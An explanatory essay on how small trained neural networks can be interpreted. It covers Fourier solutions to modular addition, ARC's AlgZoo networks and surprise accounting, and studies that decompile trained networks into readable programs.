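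Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved a result that comes closer to explaining the waves themselves. Their networks have one hidden layer and no learned embedding, and each neuron squares its input where the usual ones apply ReLU. A neuron has a weight u(a) for each first number, a weight v(b) for each second number and an output weight w(c) for each answer. It adds

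(u(a) + v(b))² · w(c)

to the logit for c.

A network's margin is the right answer's smallest lead on any pair. Any network can increase its margin by scaling up its weights, so the theorem fixes their total size and asks which network then has the largest margin. For a prime modulus p and at least 4(p−1) neurons, every network with the largest possible margin has these properties:

- In each neuron, u, v and w are cosine waves of the same frequency.
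- The phase of the output wave is the sum of the phases of the two input waves.
- Each of the (p−1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

The proof starts with one neuron and averages its contribution to the lead over all pairs and all wrong answers. Expanding the square gives u(a)², v(b)² and 2u(a)v(b). The first two average to zero, because knowing only one of the numbers says nothing about the sum. The third leaves, up to a constant,

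Σ û(j) · v̂(j) · ŵ(−j)

where û(j) is the amount of the wave with frequency j in the list u, and the sum runs over all frequencies except zero.

Each term is the product of three strengths, while the limit on the neuron's size applies to the sum of their squares. A neuron therefore contributes more when its weights are concentrated at one frequency. For example, a neuron with strength 1 in all three lists at one frequency contributes 1. If the same sum of squares is split equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to 0.71 and each product to 0.35, so the total is only 0.71.

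The rest of the proof combines single-frequency neurons into a network where every pair has the same lead and all the wrong answers tie. The smallest lead then equals the average lead, so no network of the same size can have a larger smallest lead.

Besides the squared inputs, the theorem assumes that the training set contains every pair. It also assumes a measure of network size that cubes the size of each neuron's weights before adding them up, whereas ordinary weight decay uses squares. The theorem is linked to training only indirectly, through an earlier theorem. That one guarantees that the network with the lowest possible penalised loss approaches the largest margin as the penalty on the weights shrinks towards zero, but it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find that network.

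When Morwani and colleagues trained networks under these conditions, the margin approached the theoretical maximum and nearly all of each neuron's input wave was at one frequency. In ReLU networks with the ordinary penalty, the main frequency typically had about 90% of the wave's power.

The theorem is less accurate about which frequencies a network will use. For a modulus of 113, it requires all 56, but the transformer Nanda and colleagues studied used five. The transformer's learned embedding may explain the difference, since McCracken and colleagues found that one-layer networks without a learned embedding use every frequency.

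A version of the theorem for other groups has the same problem. For networks trained on shuffles of five objects, it predicts that each neuron will use a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. It also predicts that all six non-trivial representations will appear, which they had not seen. But the theorem requires at least 1,190 neurons for this group, and their networks had 128.

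### How the starting weights choose the frequency

At the start of training, a neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* explains how one of them takes over. For each frequency in each neuron, the paper follows the strength α of the input wave, the strength β of the output wave, and their misalignment D. The misalignment is the difference between the output phase and twice the input phase, and it is zero in a trained neuron. While the weights are small, gradient descent changes these quantities approximately as follows:

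dα/dt = 2p · α · β · cos D

dβ/dt = p · α² · cos D

dD/dt = −p · (4β − α²/β) · sin D

When the waves are well aligned, cos D is close to 1 and both grow. When they are more than a quarter turn out of line, cos D is negative and they shrink. Larger output waves also tend to align faster, which further speeds up their growth.

Each frequency grows separately, because its equations don't involve any other frequency. The paper describes this as a competition, but the winner is simply the frequency that becomes large first. A small head start is enough because the growth rate rises with size. If two perfectly aligned frequencies start at strengths 1 and 1.2, each with its input and output waves in the proportion that makes those waves grow together, the second reaches 30 by the time the first reaches 5.

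The paper proves that if all frequencies start equally strong, the one with the smallest misalignment will very probably dominate. For a prime modulus, no frequency is better than another, so which one dominates depends on the random initialization. This explains why networks trained from different seeds end up with different frequencies.

The proof covers only early training, with small starting weights, squared inputs and every pair in the training set. Reducing the loss is then almost the same as increasing the average margin, which connects the proof to the theorem of Morwani and colleagues. In practice, squaring made training unstable because a few well-aligned neurons grew much larger than the rest. Training with ReLU was stable, but the input weights also gained small components at three and five times the main frequency. This fits the near-square waves that Swaroop found, since a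 square wave is made up of a main wave and smaller waves at odd multiples of its frequency.

### Structure in networks that cannot yet add

If frequencies start growing from the first steps, a network that is still memorising should already contain some of the algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports this for a network trained on 75% of the pairs modulo 23. By the end of memorisation, most neurons had a leading frequency mixed with remnants of others, and weight decay then removed the remnants. Generalising does not require the weights to shrink overall, since their average size kept growing as this network began to generalise, although the weights shrank in the modulo-113 network.

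Swaroop tested how much of the algorithm is present at this stage in attention-free ReLU networks trained to add modulo 97. Swaroop took each network at the point where it got 99% of its training pairs right but almost no unseen pairs. He measured each neuron's main frequency and phases, then replaced its weights with perfect waves of equal strength, square for the inputs and cosine for the outputs. The rebuilt networks got 85.2% of unseen pairs right on average.

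Networks trained with 30% of the answers wrong never generalised and finished with 0.40% accuracy on unseen pairs. The same replacement raised their accuracy to 95.8%. Random weights put through the same procedure scored about 1%, which is chance.

Swaroop's conclusion that grokking sharpens an algorithm that was already there is partly right, but the procedure itself supplies much of the algorithm. Swaroop also built networks from scratch with the same wave shapes, random input phases, and output phases equal to the sum of the input phases. With 256 neurons, these networks got 98.5% of pairs right. So almost any set of phases works, as long as each neuron's input phases add up to its output phase and the neurons cover the frequencies.

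So the memorising networks had mainly learned the relation between the phases, and did not yet have the right balance between neurons. When Swaroop kept each network's own wave strengths and biases (constants added to each neuron's input), the accuracy of the rebuilt early networks fell from 67–86%, depending on the number of wrong answers, to 37–63%.

This may be why Nanda and colleagues did not see the network using the final frequencies during memorisation. Restricted loss is calculated with the waves at their current strengths, so it could miss waves that are aligned but still weak. The two studies also used different kinds of network. Swaroop's procedure failed completely when the neurons used tanh, another common cut-off function.

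### What the proofs owe to symmetry

Modular addition is unusually symmetric. Adding 1 to the first number and 1 to the answer turns every correct sum into another correct sum, so no pair is harder than any other. Morwani and colleagues rely on this when they average over all pairs with equal weight. In a task with easy and hard examples, a few hard ones would determine the margin, and the average would be a poor guide to it.

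The waves also come from symmetry. The Fourier transform turns addition into multiplication, so the formula for a neuron's contribution separates into one term per frequency. The frequencies in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* grow independently for the same reason. For shuffles, the group's representations take the place of the waves. Without a group, there is no ready-made list of patterns, so there is no comparable reason to expect each neuron to settle on one.

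One can ask which network has the largest margin in any classification task, but that network need not be readable. Morwani and colleagues also found the largest-margin solution for parity, where the network must say whether the product of a few chosen inputs, each 1 or −1, is positive or negative. The neurons that maximize the margin ignore the irrelevant inputs and give the others equal weight, but parity is as symmetric as addition. They also mention an earlier proof for a task that does not depend on a group, where the correct answer is an OR of several ANDs and no input appears twice. With fixed output weights, the neurons that maximize the margin line up with the individual ANDs. So a readable solution does not strictly require a group, though here too the researchers started from a short formula made of separate parts.

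Varma and colleagues' argument does not depend on symmetry. It should apply wherever a general solution needs smaller weights than a lookup table, but it implies only that the network will generalise.

How few neurons a solution needs also depends on whether the network's activation function suits the task. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, replaced ReLU with a sine function. Two sine neurons can add any fixed number of inputs exactly, since one can compute the sine of the sum and the other its cosine. For ReLU networks without biases, they proved that adding m numbers modulo p takes at least (m−p)/(p+2) neurons. This bound is uninformative for two numbers, but adding 10,000 numbers modulo 97 would take at least 101 neurons.

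### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues doubt that gradient descent favours tidy solutions in general. They propose that it tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if a network stores one idea in several unconnected pieces, and entangled if things that ought to be independent affect each other.

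Their evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. The network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Researchers can also display each neuron's activity as a picture, which makes the whole computation visible.

The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor picked favourites from 15 pictures, and the site produced the next generation by altering the networks behind them, sometimes adding neurons. One line of breeding led to a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted that network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same layers new random weights and trained them by gradient descent to draw the same skull.

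The two networks produce pictures that look identical, but they do so differently. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network has a patchwork of patterns that becomes symmetrical only at the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network can make the mouth taller or close one eye, while every such change in the trained network distorts the skull in a meaningless way. The same contrast appeared with two other pictures, and gradient descent also gave disordered results in networks that used only ReLU.

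A tidier solution certainly existed here, because the bred network is one setting of the same weights that gradient descent was adjusting. This makes the result stronger than it may appear, since it is usually possible to say that no tidier solution existed.

One objection is that the trained network may have an order that individual neurons do not show, just as the sum in the modulo-113 network appears only when the output weights combine many neurons. Kumar and colleagues checked for this by plotting the main directions of variation in each layer and by changing the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and the bred one still changed in sensible ways. It is therefore unlikely that simple combinations of neurons hide order in the trained network, although both checks could miss a more complicated pattern.

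The comparison also mixes several causes. The bred network grew from a smaller one, visitors chose it from many alternatives, and breeding selected neuron functions that produce symmetry in one step. Kumar and colleagues accept that gradient descent may not be the cause. They expect other methods, including evolution, to produce similar disorder when they search for one fixed target.

Training also covered every pixel, unlike in modular addition, so a network could store the two halves of the skull separately and still make no mistakes. The addition networks had to answer pairs left out of training, and ungrokking shows how much their accuracy on those pairs depended on having enough training examples.

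There is much less evidence from language models. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but in three trials it gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Kumar and colleagues infer that it used different algorithms for different objects. But a single adding circuit would make the same mistake if it received a garbled version of one list.

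*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) adopts the hypothesis and restates it in causal terms, as the claim that two networks can agree on all the data and still respond differently when someone intervenes on their internal parts. The skull networks are an example of this.

### Training for small circuits

Developers can also deliberately make readability more likely. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. For simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark, they then removed as much of the model as they could while it still did the task well. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar overall loss.

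At a given model size, setting more weights to zero made the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Their models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability.

If readable circuits were the default, this constraint should have made little difference. The other results also suggest that readability depends on the pressures applied during training. Weight decay penalises large weights, and the loss falls as the right answer's lead grows. Neither rewards readability. In modular addition, the most efficient way to get a large lead with small weights happens to be a set of waves, which a person can summarise in one line because the task is symmetric. Nothing similar pushed the skull networks to use one rule for both halves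 of the picture.

Even on a symmetric task with weight decay, training can stop before it reaches the solution with the smallest weights, as seems to have happened in some of the networks trained on shuffles of five objects.

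## Can a network of 432 parameters resist full explanation?

The network that adds modulo 113 has more than 200,000 weights, yet one line describes most of what it computes. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a set of far smaller networks that have proved harder to explain. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, which here means weights. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest that it has studied in depth has 432, and ARC could not fully explain it.

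Of the networks' four tasks, ARC has spent by far the longest on reading a list of numbers and giving the position of the second-largest. Positions count from 0, so for the list 0.3, 1.2, −0.5 the answer is 0. A programmer could solve this in a few lines by tracking the two largest numbers so far and their positions.

The networks for this task are recurrent, meaning that they read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step:

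h(0) = 0

h(t+1) = ReLU(W_hh · h(t) + W_hi · x(t))

logits = W_oh · h(n)

Here x(t) is the number at position t, and h(t) is the hidden state, a list with one value per neuron. W_hi carries the new number to the neurons, W_hh carries the neurons' old values into their new ones, and W_oh turns the final state into one logit for each position. A network with d neurons and n numbers has d + d² + nd weights, which is 10 for two neurons and two numbers, 32 for four neurons and three numbers, and 432 for sixteen neurons and ten numbers. ARC wanted to explain why each network is accurate on independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on 0.

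### What ARC counts as an explanation

In ARC's view, an explanation of a trained network is a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs, meaning a number deduced from the weights, not inferred from the network's results on a sample of inputs. The estimate can be as crude as assigning 10% accuracy, before any analysis, to a network that chooses between ten positions.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a function whose structure, on a rough analysis, suggests an average output of 0. Suppose the function outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic method would count those hundred inputs as 1 but keep the estimate of 0 for the rest until someone found a reason in the function's structure to change it.

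These estimates are less strict than compact proofs, which must allow for the worst way small errors could combine. ARC assumes that parts of a network are unrelated until someone points out a relation. People reason the same way when they guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, which is sensible even without a proof. For the network that picks the largest of four numbers, ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* reports estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees Gross and colleagues could prove.

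ARC grades an estimate in two ways. The first, meant for practical purposes, compares the estimate with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Testing a network on N random lists estimates its accuracy with an average squared error of p(1 − p)/N, where p is the true accuracy. The 432-parameter network needs about 2,900 multiplications per list, so 10,000 lists take about 29 million, a trivial amount for a computer, and the result is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic method has to be at least as accurate with the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that such a method exists for any network, given suitable hints about the network's structure. A method could be accurate on a single network by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over many networks, produced either by training from different seeds or by adding noise to one network's weights.

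The stricter grade is surprise accounting. It adds up the coincidences that an explanation relies on and those it leaves unexplained, measured in bits, where one bit is a coincidence with a one-in-two chance. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs, which outputs TRUE on all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, this is like 256 coins all landing heads. Noticing that the final gate is an OR adds one bit, since it could have been an AND. But an OR of two random inputs is TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each of the 256 results now adds only 0.415 bits. The lower half of the circuit is also a mirror image of the upper half and always gives the opposite result, so one of the two must be TRUE.

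| What the explanation notices | Bits it relies on | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

ARC calls an explanation a full understanding when its total is no larger than the number of bits of selection used to produce the network. Even a lookup table can meet this standard if no other explanation has a lower total.

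### Ten parameters

With two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller. The ten-parameter network gets this wrong about once in 13,000 lists. Its method is easiest to see in an exact version that ARC built by hand:

W_hi = (+1, −1)

W_hh = rows (−1, +1) and (+1, −1)

W_oh = rows (+1, −1) and (−1, +1)

On the list (3, 1), it works as follows:

1. The neurons receive 3 and −3, and ReLU leaves a hidden state of (3, 0).
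2. The old state contributes −3 and +3, and the new number contributes +1 and −1. The totals are −2 and 2, and ReLU leaves (0, 2).
3. The logits are 0 − 2 = −2 for position 0 and 0 + 2 = 2 for position 1.

The network correctly chooses position 1. For any two numbers, the logits are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, so this version is always right.

The trained network has the same pattern of signs, once ARC has rescaled its neurons in a way that leaves the outputs unchanged, but its values are less tidy. ARC studied Δ, the logit for position 1 minus the logit for position 0. It should be positive when x₀ is the larger number and negative when x₁ is. If we plot each pair of numbers as a point on a plane, the plane divides into six wedges that meet at the origin. ReLU's cut-off comes into play only at the borders, so within each wedge Δ has the simple form

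Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and differ from wedge to wedge.

In four of the wedges, only one of the two neurons is active at the end, and it is always the one that favours the right answer. The other two wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁, so the two numbers can be arbitrarily close. Both neurons are active there, and the network is exactly right only if a₀ equals a₁. In the trained network they agree to about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048, which leaves a sliver between the line where the network changes its answer and the line where it should. The normal distribution looks the same in every direction, so the error rate is the sliver's share of a full turn. This is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. ARC made this estimate in a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of lists.

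ARC's surprise count for this argument has three items:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four weights in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the four outer wedges
- 22 bits for the near-equality of a₀ and a₁ in the two wedges along the line, at 11 bits each

The total is 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the selection that training applied, since training probably had to tune those two pairs of coefficients to be almost equal. However, the four comparisons seem to follow from the fourteen checks before them, which would lower the total to 36, though a few bits either way hardly matter for a network this small. In a discussion of ARC's method, one of its researchers acknowledged that much of the accounting remains "somewhat ambiguous or informal".

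The argument also goes through every wedge. ARC accepts that here, but would not for a network with many more steps, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The surprise would soon exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights, which is the most that training can have selected. At 32 bits per weight, that limit would be 13,824 bits for the 432-parameter network.

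### Thirty-two parameters

The next network has four neurons, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Even at this size, checking every region would be too wasteful to count as understanding, so ARC used approximate symmetries, which let one check cover several cases. The hand-built two-neuron network has an exact symmetry. Reversing the signs of both inputs swaps its neurons and swaps its logits, so half of the cases follow from the other half.

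ARC estimated the 32-parameter network's accuracy in two ways, which use different symmetries and take different amounts of computation. It roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is about the ten-parameter one. The analysis also helped ARC build a better network by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99%.

### Four hundred and thirty-two

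The largest of the three networks has sixteen neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. It has too many regions to check, even with symmetries, so ARC looked for neurons whose values have a simple meaning.

Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other fourteen. If n₂ and n₄ are their values and x is the new number, they update approximately like this:

new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

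new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

The sum of n₂ and n₄ is the running maximum, which follows from the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b. Suppose the sum is m, the largest number so far (or 0 if none has been positive). When the network reads the next number x, n₂ becomes m and n₄ becomes max(x, m) − m. Their new sum is max(x, m), the updated maximum. Both neurons start at 0, so this holds at every step. On the list 1, 3, 2, the pair (n₂, n₄) goes through (0, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 0), with sums of 1, 3 and 3.

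Neurons 6 and 7 build on this pair:

new n₆ = ReLU(n₂ − x)

new n₇ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)

By the same identity, n₇ is the largest number so far minus the latest one. Neuron 2 runs one step late, so n₆ gives the same quantity without the number just before the latest. ARC calls this a leave-one-out maximum. Neuron 1 combines all four:

new n₁ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

The running maximum in n₂ + n₄ cancels the one in n₇. The result is another leave-one-out maximum, which excludes the number two places before the latest. These values are useful for the task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the maximum becomes the second-largest number.

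ARC extended the pattern by hand to a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima. It is 99% accurate, but needs 22 neurons.

| Trained network | Its accuracy | ARC's hand-built network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 parameters | 99.99% | 100% |
| 32 parameters | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 432 parameters | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons instead of 16 |

ARC could not get much further with the trained network. Most of the other 11 neurons have strong connections to many neurons, so there is no small group to study on its own. ARC also failed to match most of the trained neurons with neurons in the hand-built network. Every formula above is approximate, and the errors grow when neurons build on other neurons, as neuron 1 builds on four others. The logits depend on all 16 neurons, so a rough account of five does not yield an accuracy figure. ARC says that producing a figure that matched sampling would be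 a major research breakthrough.

The hand-built network is readable and more accurate than the trained one, but it is also larger, with 22 neurons and 726 weights compared with 16 neurons and 432 weights. This makes the comparison weaker than the one between the two skull networks, where the tidy solution fitted into the same weights that gradient descent was adjusting. Sixteen neurons may be too few for any readable procedure that is right 95% of the time.

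### Attempts since January 2026

ARC set a public challenge to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and readers began working on the network in the comments.

One commenter on ARC's post fitted a formula to neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. Leaving aside the new number's direct contribution, the input to each was close to

a · M + b · max(S, 0)

where M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and a and b depend on how long ago M appeared. This accounted for 99.2% of the variation, or about 95% on some subsets. For neurons 1, 6 and 7 it is what ARC's account implies, since a leave-one-out maximum is S if the missing number was the largest and M if it was not. Neuron 8 was new. The commenter had not examined ten of the neurons and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

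Another reader, Martin Keane, set all but the two largest numbers in each list to zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. Its mistakes on ordinary lists must therefore come from interference by the other eight numbers. Removing almost any neuron hurt accuracy badly, so few neurons are redundant. On the simplified lists, Keane found that the hidden state moves along a spiral with each step, and that the output weights convert its angle into a position. A correction about a quarter as large distinguishes lists where the largest number comes first from lists where the second-largest does.

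Someone replied to ask whether Keane could use this to estimate the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step. Once that pattern is fixed, every step is linear, and the steps after the second number combine into one matrix. When the largest number comes first, three directions account for 94–98% of the variation in the logits. In the reverse case, a single direction accounts for 87–93%.

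This is progress towards a readable account, because a person can follow an angle that stands for a position. But the account needs a different matrix for each of the 90 pairs of positions, and it covers only lists on which the network makes no mistakes. An explanation of the 95.3% must also account for the other eight numbers.

ARC's own advances since January have been on untrained networks. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method for estimating the average output of plain layered networks with random weights. The method approximates the averages, variances and correlations of the neurons' values layer by layer, without running the network on any input. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation.

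The 432-parameter network meets none of the conditions under which this method works. The method assumes that the neurons' values stay close to a bell curve and tracks the simplest departures from it, but training can make some more complicated ones important. Its advantage is clearest in wide networks, and this one is only sixteen neurons wide. ARC also expects recurrent networks to be much harder, because using the same weights at every step allows more structure to arise. When ARC launched a contest on random networks in May 2026, it still described good estimates for trained networks as challenging, "even for tiny models". AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the contest's page, calls such estimates the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

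### The network, the methods or the standard?

ARC's standard is strict because a person can know what most parts of a network do and still be unable to calculate its accuracy. But the explanation doesn't have to make sense to anyone. ARC expects that explanations of neural networks will often be as large and incomprehensible as the networks themselves, and wants an algorithm to read them. So passing ARC's test wouldn't show that a network contains a readable algorithm, and a network that does contain one could fail because of small errors with no apparent pattern.

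A method can also compete with sampling without understanding the network. In the contest on random networks, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reported a score 4.2 times better than the sampling reference. The method still tries examples, but it chooses them more cleverly, using a fixed set of well-spread inputs that does not depend on the network. ARC excludes such methods from its goal by requiring estimates to be mechanistic, a word it has not formally defined.

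People also disagree about whether anyone could find such explanations for larger networks. In a discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one participant argued that an explanation of limited size must cover dangerous behaviour that barely affects performance, without filling up on the countless other things that also barely affect it. ARC has since said that much of what is now central to its plans came after that critique. The objection hardly applies to AlgZoo, where the quantity to explain is ordinary accuracy.

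The 432-parameter network would do only slightly better under a looser standard than ARC's. If finding parts with a clear meaning is enough, the network is partly readable, because five or six of its sixteen neurons qualify. But for modular addition, Nanda and colleagues had a formula that gave every answer correctly, and evidence that their network relied on it. Nobody in these attempts has produced a procedure that reproduces the 432-parameter network's answers on ordinary lists, so it would fail that test too. ARC's strictness is therefore not the main reason for the failure.

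The failure to explain the network fully is more likely due to the limits of present methods. ARC expects that success will require combining the search for meaningful neurons with the use of symmetries, mostly by algorithm rather than by hand, and nobody has built a method that does this. Only a few people have reported serious attempts on this network, and Keane's spiral was found soon after the network became public, so the failure so far is weak evidence that no readable account exists.

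The network itself would also be harder for any method to explain than the addition networks. It is hundreds of times smaller than the modulo-113 network, yet it needs nearly all of its neurons, and most of them connect to many others. It also gives the wrong answer for about 4.7% of lists. The addition network never makes a mistake, so any correct way to add predicts all its answers. A correct algorithm for finding the second-largest number would fail to predict the 432-parameter network's wrong answers, so an explanation that covers them has to describe how this particular set of weights produces errors.

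## How often do networks trained on other algorithmic tasks turn out to be readable?

Most of the networks described so far were hand-picked, so we can't estimate a success rate from them. A few studies come closer by applying a single method to many tasks and reporting the failures. Most of these studies automatically turn trained networks into computer programs.

### From a recurrent network to Python

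Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried this on 62 tasks with a method called MIPS. Each task turns one or two lists of whole numbers into a new list, such as a list of running totals. The networks are recurrent, like ARC's. MIPS has four steps:

1. It trains networks of many sizes and keeps the smallest one it finds that gets every test answer right.
2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs, and rounds weights that are almost whole numbers.
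3. It collects the hidden states that occur and groups those that nearly coincide. If the groups form a regular pattern, it labels each one with bits or whole numbers. The network is then a finite-state machine, which moves between labelled states according to a fixed table.
4. It searches for short formulas that reproduce the table and writes them out in Python.

In the network that adds binary numbers, for example, the hidden states form four tight clusters, which MIPS labels with two bits. One bit is the digit to write down and the other is the carry. The program does ordinary column addition. It adds the next two digits and the carry, writes down 1 if the total is odd, and carries 1 if the total is more than 1.

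MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. Fourteen of these programs only copy an item from the list or add up items. MIPS succeeded on running totals modulo 3 but failed for every modulus from 4 to 8. It also found correct programs for checking whether the last two bits, the last three bits, or all the bits so far contained an odd number of ones, but not for checking the last four bits.

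It seems unlikely that networks learn something readable for three bits and something unreadable for four, and Michaud and colleagues attribute many failures to the tool, MIPS. Sometimes noise puts a few wrong entries in the table, so no formula fits, although a person can still see the rule in it. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number, the network stores continuous quantities, but MIPS assumes a limited set of states.

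The simplification in step 2 also affects how readable the result is. On the task of summing the last five numbers, MIPS produced a program full of constants such as 198 and 483 when it ran without the simplification. With it, the program keeps the last five numbers in five slots and adds them.

The figure of 32 is therefore a minimum for these networks. But the networks were unusually favourable cases, because Michaud and colleagues looked for the smallest network that worked for each task and dropped any task that no network learned perfectly.

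### Decompiling ordinary transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did something similar for small transformers trained in the usual way. RASP is a programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. A RASP program can select positions in the input, gather information from them, and transform the values at each position.

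The method first translates the whole network into an equivalent program, with a separate variable for every route that information can take through the layers. For finding the most frequent symbol in a string, a one-layer network became 56 lines, and a four-layer network became more than 16 million. The method then removes whatever has little effect on the output and replaces learned tables with standard operations where possible. Both programs shrank to the same three lines, which compute each symbol's share of the string and use the shares as logits. MIPS had failed on tasks of this kind. The comparison is loose because the networks are different, but it supports the view that MIPS itself was the reason for those failures.

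Huang and colleagues count a program as a success if it matches the network's output at every position on at least 90% of inputs. They trained the networks on strings of up to 50 symbols but required the programs to match the networks on strings of up to 150. They succeeded on 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks and 9 of 17 formal languages, which are rules about which strings are allowed, such as "no three zeros in a row".

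For each task, Huang and colleagues kept the network that performed best on long strings. Decompilation failed on three algorithmic tasks (parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols), and in these even the best network performed badly on long strings. They conclude that such networks contain no short program to find, and regard the failure to decompile them as a finding about the networks.

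That may be right for those three, but it doesn't cover all the failures. Five of the formal-language networks were 100% accurate at every length tested and still could not be decompiled, including the one for "no three zeros in a row". The method also worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep, but not up to 3 deep. It requires that a rescaling step called layer normalisation can be replaced by a fixed linear operation, and all five networks failed this requirement. Dropping the requirement did not help much, because most networks that failed it still needed a large share of their connections. So it is unclear whether the failures come from the tool or the networks.

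Keeping the best network for each task also inflates the success rate. For the eight algorithmic tasks where decompilation had worked, Huang and colleagues trained ten networks per task from different seeds and decompiled 56 of the 80. They decompiled all ten networks for sorting, but only one of ten for counting up from one number to another. The overall rate of 70% is the closest figure in these studies to a success rate for ordinary training, although it excludes the three tasks where decompilation had failed.

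Networks trained on the same task sometimes gave different programs. Seven networks trained on one of the copying tasks gave four between them, though all ten trained to find the most frequent symbol gave the same one.

### Networks designed to be readable

If ordinary training often gives unreadable results, researchers can restrict the network so that it has to be readable. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, built a transformer whose attention can only copy single values and whose neurons work in small groups that usually take two numbers each. Training gradually forces each part of the network to either read a possible input fully or ignore it.

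They left out tasks whose rule their formula search could not express. For the remaining 24 whole-number tasks, most of them from the MIPS list, they extracted exact programs for 20. MIPS had solved 21 of the same 24. Both methods failed on dividing a binary number by 3, simulating a particle in a magnetic field, and checking brackets. The two methods used different kinds of network, so the tasks themselves are probably part of the difficulty.

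The design also determines which algorithm the network learns. Zhang and colleagues' network normally found the larger of the last two numbers, x and y, by using its neurons to compute y + ReLU(x − y). When they removed the neurons, the network learned to find the larger number with attention and copy it.

A 2023 design called Transformer Programs converts directly into Python after training. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) measured how often such programs get a complete answer right. They trained networks of many sizes on nine tasks and reported the best result for each task. The best networks got 100% of answers completely right on sorting, but only 16.45% on ranking numbers by how often they occur and 2.73% on addition. Better training data later raised the addition score to 76.30%.

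Converting a network into a readable program can itself reduce accuracy. Partway through one training run on addition, before the choices had become all-or-nothing, the network got 90.5% of complete answers right, while the program extracted from it at that point got 14.16%. Gradient descent had found a good solution, but it depended on blending options that the readable program must choose between.

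Having the code also doesn't guarantee that a person can understand the algorithm. Given the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the ranking program should answer 4, 3, 1, but it answered 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the second 4 to a line that correctly counts four 4s. The program multiplies this count by learned weights, which take 8.6 points off the score for 3 but only 1.4 off the score for 4, so it outputs 4 again. They could explain individual answers this way but could not recover the ranking algorithm as a whole, so the program fails the test that a person can follow it from input to output.

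### Shortcuts that break on unusual inputs

A network can also solve a task by an unexpected procedure. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies automata, machines that read symbols one at a time and are always in one of a fixed number of states. The automaton for parity has two states, even and odd, and switches between them whenever it reads a 1.

A transformer with a few layers cannot carry out 100 such steps one after another, but Liu and colleagues proved that it can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes about seven rounds. Parity needs only one layer. Attention spread evenly over the string gives the number of ones, and the neurons convert this number into "even" or "odd". On 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the automaton goes through odd, odd, even, odd, odd, while the shortcut counts three ones and answers "odd".

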